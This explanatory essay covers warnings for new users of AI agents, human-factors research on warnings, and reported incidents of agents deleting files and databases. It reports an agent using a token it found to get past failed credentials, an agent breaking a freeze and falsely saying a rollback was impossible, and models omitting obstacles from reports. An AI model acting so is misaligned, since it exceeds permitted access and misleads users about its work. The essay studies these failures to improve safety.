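# Warning new users of AI agents about confident errors and the need for careful prompts

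## What agents do and what a warning is for

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, running commands or using websites, rather than only answering in text. Agents make mistakes, some of them serious even on small jobs. Tom's Hardware reports in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* that a professor who wanted pages renumbered lost a year of lecture notes, later recovered through Dropbox. Vendors publish warnings about such mistakes. How much these warnings can help first-time users depends partly on how agents work and partly on how warnings work for any product.

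### From request to report

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's agent Codex, distinguishes asking a chatbot questions from delegating tasks of several steps to an agent, which can inspect files, execute commands and make changes.

"Tidy my Downloads folder" is a likely first request to an agent, since vendors suggest it. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), the launch announcement for an agent aimed at people who are not programmers, gives sorting and renaming downloads as its first example. An agent moves and deletes the files itself, whereas a chatbot would only give advice, perhaps to make a folder for invoices and delete old installers.

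The two differ little mechanically. Both use a language model, which takes in text and produces text. An agent adds a program around the model, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model outputs either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to list a folder's contents. The program runs any tool call, adds the result to the text and queries the model again, until the model outputs a message with no further tool call. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's manual for its programming agent, describes much the same loop and adds that without tools Claude can only respond with text.

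For the Downloads folder the loop might go like this:

1. Reading. The agent lists the file names, dates and sizes, and opens a few files whose names reveal nothing.
2. Planning. It settles on a scheme. The user never said whether tidying includes deleting, or whether two contracts with similar names count as duplicates. An instruction that leaves open something the agent must settle to do the task is an underspecified prompt. Sometimes the agent asks. In Anthropic's *Cowork, a research preview*, a tutorial that proposes organizing the desktop as an exercise, Claude puts a few questions about grouping and then gets to work.
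3. Acting. It creates folders, renames and moves files, and deletes what it has classed as duplicates.
4. Reporting. It writes a closing message: the folder is sorted and the duplicates are gone.

The model that chose the actions also writes the closing message, which is a summary, not a log of what happened on the disk. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a loop of this kind stops when Claude judges the task complete or needs more context, and the user receives "something it believes works". In programming, the agent can often run tests before it reports, but a tidied folder has no tests to run. The agent's work can contain a silent defect, an error that causes no visible failure. For example, if the agent deletes the signed copy of a contract and keeps the unsigned one, nothing crashes and no error message appears.

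### Wrong answers and wrong actions

Bad advice does nothing until somebody follows it, so a user who reads "delete all files older than a year" has time to remember that those files include tax returns. An agent may delete them in the middle of its loop, and the user learns of it afterwards, if the report mentions it. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* tells staff and students that mistakes matter more when Claude takes real actions than when it gives advice. The user can interrupt the agent only while watching it, and Bolin notes that a single turn may contain hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's product page *Claude Cowork* advertises that the agent keeps going after the user closes the laptop.

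Many of an agent's mistakes are easy to fix. An irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a file, is one that the user cannot undo with the means at hand. The same deletion is only a nuisance if the user's cloud storage keeps old versions. Claude Code saves a snapshot of a file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version. The snapshots cover only file changes, and Anthropic states that they cannot reverse actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems.

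A confident error is a wrong action or statement that the agent presents with no sign of doubt, whatever went on inside the model. An agent makes a confident error if it wrongly guesses which contract is the duplicate, deletes it and reports "duplicates removed". If it had written "I could not tell which of these two was final, and removed the older one", the deletion would be just as wrong, but the user would know where to look. Researchers use the term overreliance for a user's acceptance of wrong output or actions from an AI system.

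### Two kinds of newcomer

A first-time user is someone new to agents, who may be an expert or a beginner in the work itself. For example, an accountant who gives an agent a folder of regional sales figures will probably spot an absurd total, but may not know that the agent can overwrite the original figures. By contrast, somebody who has used agents for months but never built a website may ask for one with a login page. This person knows what the agent can access and change, but cannot tell a secure login page from an insecure one.

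A warning can help the accountant a good deal, because two sentences are enough to explain that the agent can change and delete original files and should therefore be given copies. A warning that short won't teach the other user to judge a login page, so that user needs a test, a reviewer or a smaller task.

The accountant's situation is becoming more common. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex had more than five million weekly users in June. About a fifth were knowledge workers, a group growing more than three times as fast as developers. Programmers usually keep a version history they can use to undo changes, but a folder of contracts often has none. The tasks are also getting larger. Johnston and colleagues estimate that the share of individual Codex users who submit at least one request that would take an experienced person over eight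 hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

Some people will become first-time users of agents without noticing. In September 2026, Anthropic began to make Cowork's abilities available from any conversation, "without choosing a mode first" (*Release notes*, 2026). Someone who has had two years of harmless chats can now start an agent from the same text box.

### Why tell users, and what it costs

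The most obvious reason to tell people about an agent's errors is that they may then prefer not to delegate. *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions* (Laughery and Wogalter, 2020), which discusses consumer products, includes among the purposes of a warning helping people make an informed choice about whether to use a product at all. Users of agents can also choose to delegate only some tasks. A user who knows the risk might let the agent sort the Downloads folder but sort the family photographs by hand.

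For users who do delegate, Anthropic's help page *Use Claude Cowork safely* recommends setting up a dedicated working folder, backing up important files, and manually approving actions where mistakes would be hard to undo, such as making purchases or sending messages. A backup helps only if it exists before the agent starts, so this kind of advice is of little use after the first task.

Disclosure can also tell people where to look for errors. Few users will open four hundred renamed files one by one. Anthropic tells them not to expect to validate every command, but to watch for files they never mentioned and for a task that grows beyond the request. Shape of AI's *Caveat*, part of a catalogue of interface patterns, argues that "Check dates for accuracy" is more useful than a blanket warning because it tells the user what to verify. The equivalent for the tidied folder would be "check what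 I treated as duplicates". Errors matter to users beyond the damage to their files, since Anthropic's help page makes them responsible for every action Claude takes on their behalf.

But warning too much can also do harm. A frightening notice may put somebody off a tool that would have saved them an evening, and people who keep seeing notices that never matter learn to skip them. This loss of attention through repetition is called habituation. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002), a review of two decades of experiments, concludes that the more often people encounter a warning, the less likely they are to notice it.

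The worry that warnings put people off has less support. Google PAIR's *Set the right expectations*, part of its guidance for designers of AI products, concedes that a notice of possible error may lower trust in a particular prediction, but expects people to use the product more in the long run because it disappoints them less. This is design advice, not a measured result, and it concerns predictions; a user who loses files to an agent's mistake may stop using the product altogether. Fear of losing customers is a reason to make warnings milder, whereas habituation is a reason to give fewer of them and tie each to a real risk.

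### What a warning has to get through

Wogalter's Communication-Human Information Processing model is a simple model of why warnings fail. It follows a message from its source through a channel to a receiver, then through the receiver's attention, comprehension, attitudes and beliefs, and motivation, and finally to behaviour. People must notice the warning, understand it, believe it and act on it. *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* describes each stage as a potential bottleneck that can stop the process.

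The caution in Anthropic's launch announcement could fail in several ways. It tells users that Claude can delete local files if instructed to and might misinterpret instructions, so they should give very clear guidance. Someone who installs the app without reading the announcement won't see the caution. A hasty reader may conclude that a request is safe if it doesn't contain the word "delete". After a dozen sessions without trouble, a reader who understood the caution may doubt that it still applies. Even a reader who believes it may put off making a backup.

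As an illustration, if four in five people got past each of the four steps, about 41 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) would take the precaution. Wording that everyone understood would raise the figure only to 51 percent.

Some of the losses are avoidable. Wogalter and colleagues recommend that a warning have four parts: a signal word such as "warning", the hazard, its consequences and an instruction for avoiding it. They also find that warnings work best when they appear close to the hazard in time and space. In one experiment they cite, 98 percent of participants noticed a warning fixed to the file cabinet they were working on.

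They also found that people are more likely to notice a warning the first time they use a product than when they switch to a similar one. Visual Expert, a human-factors consultancy, adds that warnings work best on people who are new to a task and already suspect a risk, and worst on people who perceive none. A chat user who moves to an agent in the same window faces a new risk in a product that feels familiar, which is close to the worst case for a warning. This is an extrapolation, because most of the research concerns physical goods such as medicine bottles and power tools. Wogalter and colleagues note that even for such goods, researchers have tested very few real-world warnings, and many studies measure what people intend to do because observing what they actually do is costly or risky.

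### Remove, guard, warn

Safety engineers regard a warning as the last resort. Their safety hierarchy puts removing the hazard by design first, guarding people against it second and warning them third. Laughery and Wogalter put warnings last because people may miss them, misunderstand them or lack the motivation to comply. One of their examples is a turkey fryer that tips over easily and spills hot oil. The manual includes a warning to keep children and pets away, but a fourth leg or a ring around the base would do more to prevent accidents, at little or no extra cost.

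An agent that tidies folders could work on a copy, or it could move files to a recoverable bin and have no way to delete them permanently. Either change removes most of the hazard. A guard leaves the hazard in place but puts something between it and the user. One kind of guard is an approval prompt, which lets the user allow or refuse a specific action before the agent takes it. Cowork uses one for permanent deletion. Another guard is auto mode, in which an automated check decides, instead of the user, whether each action may go ahead. Auto mode is the built-in default for interactive sessions in current versions of Claude Code.

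These guards differ in how much they depend on people's attention. Laughery and Wogalter describe a punch press that runs only while the operator holds down two switches, one with each hand, so no finger can be under the piston. This works even when the operator is distracted. An approval prompt stops the action, but a user can click "Allow" without reading it, in which case the prompt protects no better than a warning label.

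Advice about prompting also belongs on the lowest rung. Laughery and Wogalter treat training and workplace rules as similar to warnings because all of them mostly try to inform people and influence what they do. Advice such as "give very clear guidance" works the same way.

Safer design also has limits. Most car makers let front seats recline so far that the belt stops protecting the passenger, partly because they believe customers want the feature, and they use the manual to warn against reclining that far. Agent users want files changed, so a vendor cannot remove every hazardous ability and still have a product. Laughery and Wogalter treat warnings as a complement to safer design, not a substitute for it. Warnings must cover the hazards that safeguards miss. For instance, Cowork's deletion prompt does not cover what Anthropic calls computer use, in which Claude operates the screen directly.

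### Where a vendor can warn

A vendor can reach users through six channels, listed roughly in the order in which people meet them:

- Advertising and launch announcements, which people read before they have a task in hand. Anthropic's product page for Cowork tells visitors to "Say what, not how" and assures them that deleting anything needs their approval, without the exception for computer use.
- The first-run screen. It is one part of onboarding, which covers everything a product shows, asks or teaches between sign-up and the end of the first few tasks.
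- The standing disclaimer, a fixed notice such as "AI can make mistakes", shown whatever the task or risk. Shape of AI locates it most often just below the text box and asks whether users have already stopped seeing it.
- The help page, which has room for detail and reaches only those who go looking.
- The approval prompt, which appears just before a specific action and can name the file at stake.
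- The agent's own words, meaning its questions before it starts, its remarks along the way and its closing report. These can be as specific as the task itself, but they come from the same model whose mistakes the user needs to hear about.

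## How an agent causes damage without showing doubt

Confident errors arise at three points in an agent's work. The agent can start from a wrong assumption about which files or systems a task covers, fill a gap in its knowledge with a guess and act on it, or describe the finished work falsely. Most of the recorded cases come from users' social media posts and from news reports based on those posts. These cases help show how errors happen, but they are nearly useless for estimating how often, because few people post about a folder that an agent sorted correctly and users can't report defects they haven't found.

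### Wrong assumptions about scope or place

In September 2026 a developer was using Claude Code to repair software that analyses historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer asked the agent to copy the files it needed, make and test its fixes on the copies, and leave the original working environment alone. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) quotes the instruction, which is hard to fault, as "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original".

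The work consisted of eleven jobs, and the first ten went well. The last was to rebuild a test area called the "mirror", which contained 614 Windows junctions. A junction looks like a folder but points to a folder elsewhere on the computer, in this case to the developer's live files. While clearing out the mirror, the agent emptied every folder it came to without checking which ones were junctions, so it followed the pointers and emptied the real folders too. It deleted about 55,550 files, of which about 7,300 were due to be deleted anyway and 48,218 were live work. By the figures in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, the agent deleted more than 450 live files a second, too fast for anyone watching to save much.

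The deletion also destroyed the file history that the developer could have used to restore the files. Git, the tool programmers use to keep that history, had stored it on the same machine. InternetUA reports that Git could still list thousands of file names afterwards but no longer had the contents, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the history as unrecoverable. People on Reddit suggested file-recovery software and Windows's shadow copies, but it is unclear whether either worked. Cross adds that nobody has independently verified the account, and the original Reddit post has since disappeared.

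A month earlier, a Reddit user had asked Claude Opus 5 to make a backup. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent made the backup and then decided that it had put it in the wrong place. The agent seems to have been confused by the way the folder's path was written. It was working in a Unix-style command line on Windows, where a folder that Windows calls C:\Users\name appears as /c/Users/name. It expected the first form, saw the second, and mistook the user's whole profile folder for a stray backup. It then ran "rm -rf" on the folder, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation or using the recycle bin. Afterwards it said, "Sorry, typo." It is unclear whether the user got the files back.

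Neither user had asked the agent to delete anything they wanted to keep. In both cases, the agent did the damage while cleaning up around the task, and someone rereading the words "make a backup" would see no reason to worry about deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a third case, in which cleaning up was the task itself. Sebastien Guillemot, a developer who often uses agents, was tired of the junk they left in his computer's temporary folder. He asked Claude Fable for a script that would give each agent its own temporary folder and empty it afterwards. The agent suggested extra code to detect agents that were still running, and Guillemot found the result far too complicated.

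The agent then began a safety review of its own script. Anthropic's software flagged the work as risky and switched the session from Fable to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 ran a test of the deletion command, which wiped Guillemot's home directory, 700 gigabytes that included a week's work. Tom's Hardware blames a "variable collision", which usually means two parts of a program use the same name for different things, and suggests switching models may have contributed. It is unclear how much Guillemot recovered.

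Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that in July Opus 5 mistook a live production database for a test database and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data.

William Baude's case is the best known of the file deletions and the least well explained. Baude, the University of Chicago law professor mentioned earlier, posted on November 5, 2026 that Claude had deleted his lecture notes the day before while he was at lunch. When someone asked him online what he had told Claude to do, he replied that the task was just to update the page numbers in old class notes, according to Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026). In a screenshot he posted, Claude reported that it had found a wrong page reference but had not corrected the notes, and that it had accidentally deleted his final syllabus for fall 2026 and all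 the 2023 class notes in the top-level folder. Baude restored everything from Dropbox.

Sigmalive's *Καθηγητής βγήκε για διάλειμμα και η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη του διέγραψε τις σημειώσεις* (2026) notes that it is unclear which Claude feature Baude was using or how the deletion came about, and Cross adds that the model is undisclosed. It is also unclear whether Baude was new to agents. The case therefore belongs with the wrong assumptions only provisionally. The agent deleted files outside the request, but the cause could have been a misread instruction or a fault in the software around the model.

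### Guesses that become actions

Sometimes an agent runs into an obvious obstacle and could stop and ask. This happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, was using the programming tool Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6. It is unclear exactly what Crane asked the agent to do, but the task was routine and in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the system where mistakes are supposed to be harmless.

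Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* gives the steps:

1. The agent's credentials failed.
2. It searched the local files for another way in and found an access token, a kind of password for programs, with very broad permissions.
3. It used the token to send a deletion command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
4. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation.

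The agent guessed that the deletion was safe and did not check. The command ran on the live database, and Crane writes that it deleted the database and all the backups stored with it in nine seconds. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* explains that the backups were lost because Railway kept them on the same storage volume as the data. The token also worked across environments, which let an error in staging reach production.

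PocketOS was down for more than 30 hours, and some of its customers could barely operate. TechSpot reports that the company rebuilt what it could by hand. MITSMR Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the data was eventually recovered. According to Particle.news, Railway has since added a delay before deletions take effect.

The reported steps suggest that the agent understood what Crane wanted and chose a reckless way around an obstacle. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its AI incident database with an AI-generated summary, instead attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". The difference matters for warnings, because advice to describe the task more clearly addresses misinterpretation and would probably have done little here.

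Alexey Grigorev's case is more complicated because his agent, Claude Code, did object to part of his plan. Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, describes the case in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026). He wanted to move a second, smaller website to Amazon's cloud and have it share the course platform's infrastructure. Claude Code advised him to keep the two separate, but he went ahead anyway to save a little money.

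Both sites now depended on Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what it has built. Grigorev had changed computers and left that file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as absent and began to build duplicates. He stopped it and asked the agent to remove the duplicates. He also gave the agent an archive containing the old state file, which the agent then used. The agent proposed the command "terraform destroy" as cleaner than removing the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought that sounded reasonable and let it go ahead. But the state file now listed the live course platform, so the command removed it, along with a database of two and a half years of student work and the database's automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see from his own account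 and restored the data about a day later.

The agent advised against his plan to share the infrastructure, but it did not warn him about the command that did the damage. It recommended that command as the tidier option. A user who had learned to rely on the agent to point out risks would have had some reason to do so, but would still have lost the database.

### False reports

The best-known false report by an agent is from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, had spent a little over a week building an application with the agent of Replit, a service for making software by describing it. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. By his account on X, the agent nevertheless ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.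 When Lemkin confronted it, the agent admitted what it had done but told him that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved version, was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked.

The agent's first error was an action that Lemkin could reverse. The false statement could have done more lasting harm, since a user who believed it would have given up on data that was still there. A first-time user who wants to know whether a deletion can be reversed will usually ask the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which protects people whatever the agent tells them.

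In the 2026 cases the agents were mostly candid afterwards. Claude told Baude about the deletion before he had noticed it, said that the files were still missing, and asked whether he would restore them from Dropbox or wanted it to try. In the junction case the agent told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something. This candour helps, since users who learn of a loss at once have a better chance of recovering their files. But these cases don't show that false reports have become rare, because a user will notice a missing syllabus whatever the agent says but may never discover a false report about a spreadsheet. The candour also came after the deletions, and no agent had shown any sign of doubt beforehand, when it would have helped.

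These confessions also explain less than they seem to. Tom's Hardware quotes Claude telling Baude, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness", but the cause of that deletion remains unknown. Crane's agent listed the safety rules it had broken and admitted to guessing. A model writes such a text afterwards, from the record of the session. The text may be right that the record contains no check before the deletion, but it is much weaker evidence of why the agent didn't check, because "carelessness" is what a person would say in that position.

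A report can also mislead by leaving something out. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) gives the results of tests OpenAI ran for this before releasing the two models in November 2026. The new models did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Suppose a user asks for the total of twelve regional spreadsheets and the agent finds only eleven. If it reports "I added up the regional sales and the total is 4.1 million", it hasn't invented a fact, but the total is wrong and the user has no reason to look for the twelfth file. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions. Still, users can't assume that a newer model that acts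 better will also report its work more fully.

### What the users had been told

These cases are poor evidence on whether warnings work, because in most of them it is unclear what warnings the user had seen. Anthropic publishes cautions about deletion and backups, but it is unclear whether Baude, Guillemot, the developer with the junctions, the user who wanted a backup or the developer in Antipov's report had read any of them. Crane may have received more encouragement than caution. TechSpot reports that Railway had been promoting coding agents to its customers, and that Crane believed he was using one just as the company encouraged. It is also unclear what Replit had told Lemkin about its agent. Only Grigorev is known to have received a specific warning, and he disregarded it.

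More is known about the warnings users gave their agents. The developer with the junctions had put the originals off limits, Lemkin had declared his freeze, and Crane's agent was working under explicit rules against destructive actions. All three agents caused damage anyway. Most of these users were programmers, who tend to know more about backups and permissions than someone handing an agent a folder of invoices for the first time.

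### Why fluent wording does not track correctness

People can often tell when a colleague is unsure because the colleague hesitates, hedges or goes off to check. Sounding certain without knowing takes a person some effort or dishonesty. Users who rely on the same signs with an agent will misjudge it. A language model is trained to produce likely continuations of text, and confident, well-formed sentences are among the likeliest. It can write "I removed the duplicates" just as easily when the files were not duplicates, because reports on such tasks normally contain sentences like that, and the model can write them without anything having confirmed that they are true.

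Later training can make this worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is never worse and nearly always better. Developers who pick models by their scores will therefore tend to pick ones that guess.

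The paper proposes penalising wrong answers. Suppose that a test states a threshold t and takes off t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. The average gain from guessing is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75 percent a mistake costs three points, and a model that is 60 percent sure loses 0.6 points on average by answering. It does better to admit that it doesn't know.

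The argument concerns questions and answers, so applying it to agents is an extrapolation, though a fairly natural one. If a test only checks whether the agent finished the task, an agent that stops to ask which of two contracts is final gets no credit for asking, while an agent that picks one will sometimes be right. However, developers can and do reward agents for asking.

Scoring doesn't explain every case. An agent that is unsure which contract is final could say so. The agent that emptied the junctions seems to have had no doubt to report, since it treated them as ordinary folders and never raised the question of where they led. Better incentives for admitting doubt, or a request to "tell me if you're unsure", can get the first agent to speak up but wouldn't help with the second.

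### How often models guess, and how well agents judge themselves

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. What it calls the hallucination rate is

wrong answers ÷ (all questions − correct answers).

This rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, rather than declining to answer, out of all those it failed to answer correctly. The firm reported a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), the rate was 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

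Differences that large suggest that guessing depends a good deal on how a company trains its models and is not a fixed property of the technology. They also mean that "AI can make mistakes" describes quite different behaviour depending on the model behind it. But the rate is easy to misread. It is not the share of a model's answers that are wrong, because the correct answers are missing from the denominator. Take two imaginary models, each facing 100 questions:

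| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90 | 40 |
| Hallucination rate | 59% | 11% |
| Wrong answers | about 6 | about 7 |
| Questions declined | about 4 | about 53 |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | about 6% | about 14% |

When Model B doesn't know the answer, it is far more likely to say so, yet the answers it does give are more than twice as likely to be wrong because it knows so much less. A user deciding whether to trust an answer needs the bottom row. The hallucination rate shows how far the user can take a lack of expressed doubt as a good sign. At a rate of 59 percent, a model that doesn't know the answer gives one anyway more often than it says it doesn't know.

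The test also covers factual questions rather than file operations. A model that declines to name the author of an obscure book may still readily delete a folder.

A more direct approach is to ask agents how likely they are to succeed and then see whether they do. Kaddour and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, did this for programming tasks, asking before, during and after the work. A well-calibrated agent would succeed on about 80 percent of the tasks to which it gave an 80 percent chance. The agents were far too optimistic. In the most striking result, an agent that succeeded on 22 percent of tasks predicted success on 77 percent.

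Agents' estimates of their own success tended to separate successes from failures somewhat better when made before the task than in a standard review afterwards, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Estimates were most accurate when the researchers told the agent to look for bugs instead of asking whether the work was correct. The models in the study date from around the start of 2026 and several generations have followed, so the size of the gap may well have changed. The result about reviews seems more likely to last, because an agent checking its own work tends to start from the same assumptions that produced the error. For example, an agent that has mistaken a junction for a folder will probably still think its plan is sound when it checks it again.

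### Small risks over many tasks

An error rate that sounds negligible for one task can add up over a year of use. As an illustration, suppose that an agent makes one damaging error per 1,000 tasks and that each task carries the same risk, independently of the others. The chance that a single task goes well is 0.999, and the chance that 500 in a row go well is 0.999 multiplied by itself 500 times. The chance of at least one damaging error is therefore

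1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39,

or about 39 percent. Somebody who delegates two tasks every working day gets to 500 in about a year. If the agent were ten times safer, with one damaging error per 10,000 tasks, the figure would fall to about 5 percent.

The rate of one in 1,000 and the independence of errors are both assumptions, and the true rate surely varies with the agent, the task and what the agent has access to. Some users have a folder full of junctions or a token that gives access to everything, and others have nothing similar. If half of all users faced a risk of two in 1,000 and the other half faced none, the average risk per task would be the same, but only about 32 percent of users would suffer an error within 500 tasks. For those at risk the chance would be 63 percent, and they could not easily tell which half they were in.

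Experience is a poor guide to errors this rare. At one error per 1,000 tasks, about 95 percent of users will get through their first 50 tasks without any damage, which is almost what they would see if the agent were perfectly safe. The developer with the junctions had watched ten repair jobs go well before the eleventh went wrong.

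## Why users miss an agent's errors

A user who knows about an error can often repair it, from a backup or by asking the agent to redo the work. Errors that give no sign are harder to deal with because the user has to look for them. In 2026, several research groups observed or interviewed people who were checking AI-generated work. Most were programmers and many had used agents for some time, but they still missed a large share of the errors.

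### Judging by surface signs

Reading everything an agent has done can take longer than doing the job by hand, so people look for quicker signs that it went well, such as a report that the agent has finished, a plausible result, or a program that runs. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of informal writing about building software through prompts, calls one such habit "run-and-see validation", which means taking a successful run as proof that the code is correct.

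A program can show all of these signs and still have a silent defect, though they do help rule out obvious failures, such as a program that won't start. The agent of Lovable, a service for building apps from descriptions, wrote an access check that let in people it should have blocked. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), the faulty check went out in more than 170 apps without anyone noticing. An app's owner who logs in and sees the right page can't tell from that what a stranger would see.

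People may also question work less when it looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) compares conversations in which Claude produced something like a document or a program with those in which it did not. Users who received a finished product gave more detailed instructions but were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7) or question the reasoning (3.1). The differences are small, and Anthropic notes that users may have tested the product outside the conversation.

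Users check an agent's work even less closely after it has done well. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI. One described examining the system's work at first and becoming "mindless" once it was clearly doing a good job. Usage data fit this account. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom. Some of that trust is reasonable, since users don't need to check every renamed file.

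### An experiment with silent defects

After the interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions, such as one that adds up a member's charges and refunds. The agent wrote its code directly into the file, where the participant could read it, edit it, run it on examples or ask the agent about it. Before submitting a function, the participant had to run automated checks on it, and it had to pass. The instructions at the start explained that these checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that every requirement was met.

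The researchers controlled what the agent produced. Each participant was meant to get two functions with correct code, two with a silent defect that passed the checks, and two with a defect that made the checks fail and came with a comment exposing the problem. People readily spotted the visible failures but resolved only 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 percent.

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they chose 4 or 5. In the first round of tasks, confidence averaged 4.30 among participants who resolved the defect and 4.12 among those who did not, so it barely indicated whether the code was right. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. This doesn't prove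 that slower checking would have caught more defects, because fixing a defect also takes time.

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found a similar gap. They asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. The programmers recognised 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing, and were equally confident about both. Since half of the assertions were wrong, a verdict of "correct" was right only about 59 percent of the time. Plain-language explanations, which agents usually supply with their work, gave no overall benefit, and poor ones raised confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no explanation.

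A review that finds nothing should therefore reassure people only a little. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pieces of agent work contain a silent defect, and that a reviewer catches 39 of them and raises no false alarms. The reviewer then approves 961 pieces, 900 sound and 61 defective. About 6 percent of the approved work is defective, down from 10 percent before the review.

The instructions about the automated checks were in effect a warning, and they were more useful than "AI can make mistakes" because they specified which sign participants should not rely on. Even so, one participant said afterwards that they assumed the solution was correct when the test cases and the checks both passed. The experiment cannot measure how much the instructions helped, because every participant received them. Without them, participants might have caught even fewer defects.

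### Where the checking went wrong

Few participants skipped checking altogether. The researchers traced how far each of the 71 attempts got:

| Stage reached | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| A check aimed at a risk in this particular task | 40 |
| Evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

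Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28. The largest group of failures came early, with 23 attempts in which participants ran only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what for. The billing task shows why such checks fail. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so the supplied example looked fine, and so would a test with a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should then be zero. In five attempts, participants produced this kind of evidence but did not see what it meant.

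Some defects were also much harder to notice than others. Nine of 12 participants caught the one in the billing task, but only one of 12 noticed that the agent had merged back-to-back classes as though they overlapped. The overall figure of 39 percent depends on which defects the researchers chose, so it is weak evidence of how many errors people miss in ordinary work.

### How long a failure keeps people alert

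Someone who has just seen an agent fail has good reason to check its work more closely. One interviewee said that finding a made-up citation "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

That drop is large, but the 11 attempts came from only six people. The difference remained after an adjustment for task difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues still call it only suggestive. Overall, participants caught about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39 percent) as after one (40 percent). If alertness does fade after a single success, it will rarely last until an agent's next serious error, which may be hundreds of tasks away.

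Participants did get better at detecting silent defects after the researchers showed them, halfway through, how their first three solutions had done. They caught 10 of 36 before and 18 of 35 after. They did not check more often in the second half, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since there was no comparison group that was not shown its results. Average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Learning about one's own misses may have a more lasting effect than watching the agent fail, but the study is too small to establish this.

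### Skill in the work and experience with agents

Participants who rated themselves beginners in Python resolved 16.7 percent of their silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced programmers 57.1 percent. Experience with agents made no detectable difference, which complicates the focus on first-time users. People who often delegated tasks of several steps were no more thorough than those who seldom did.

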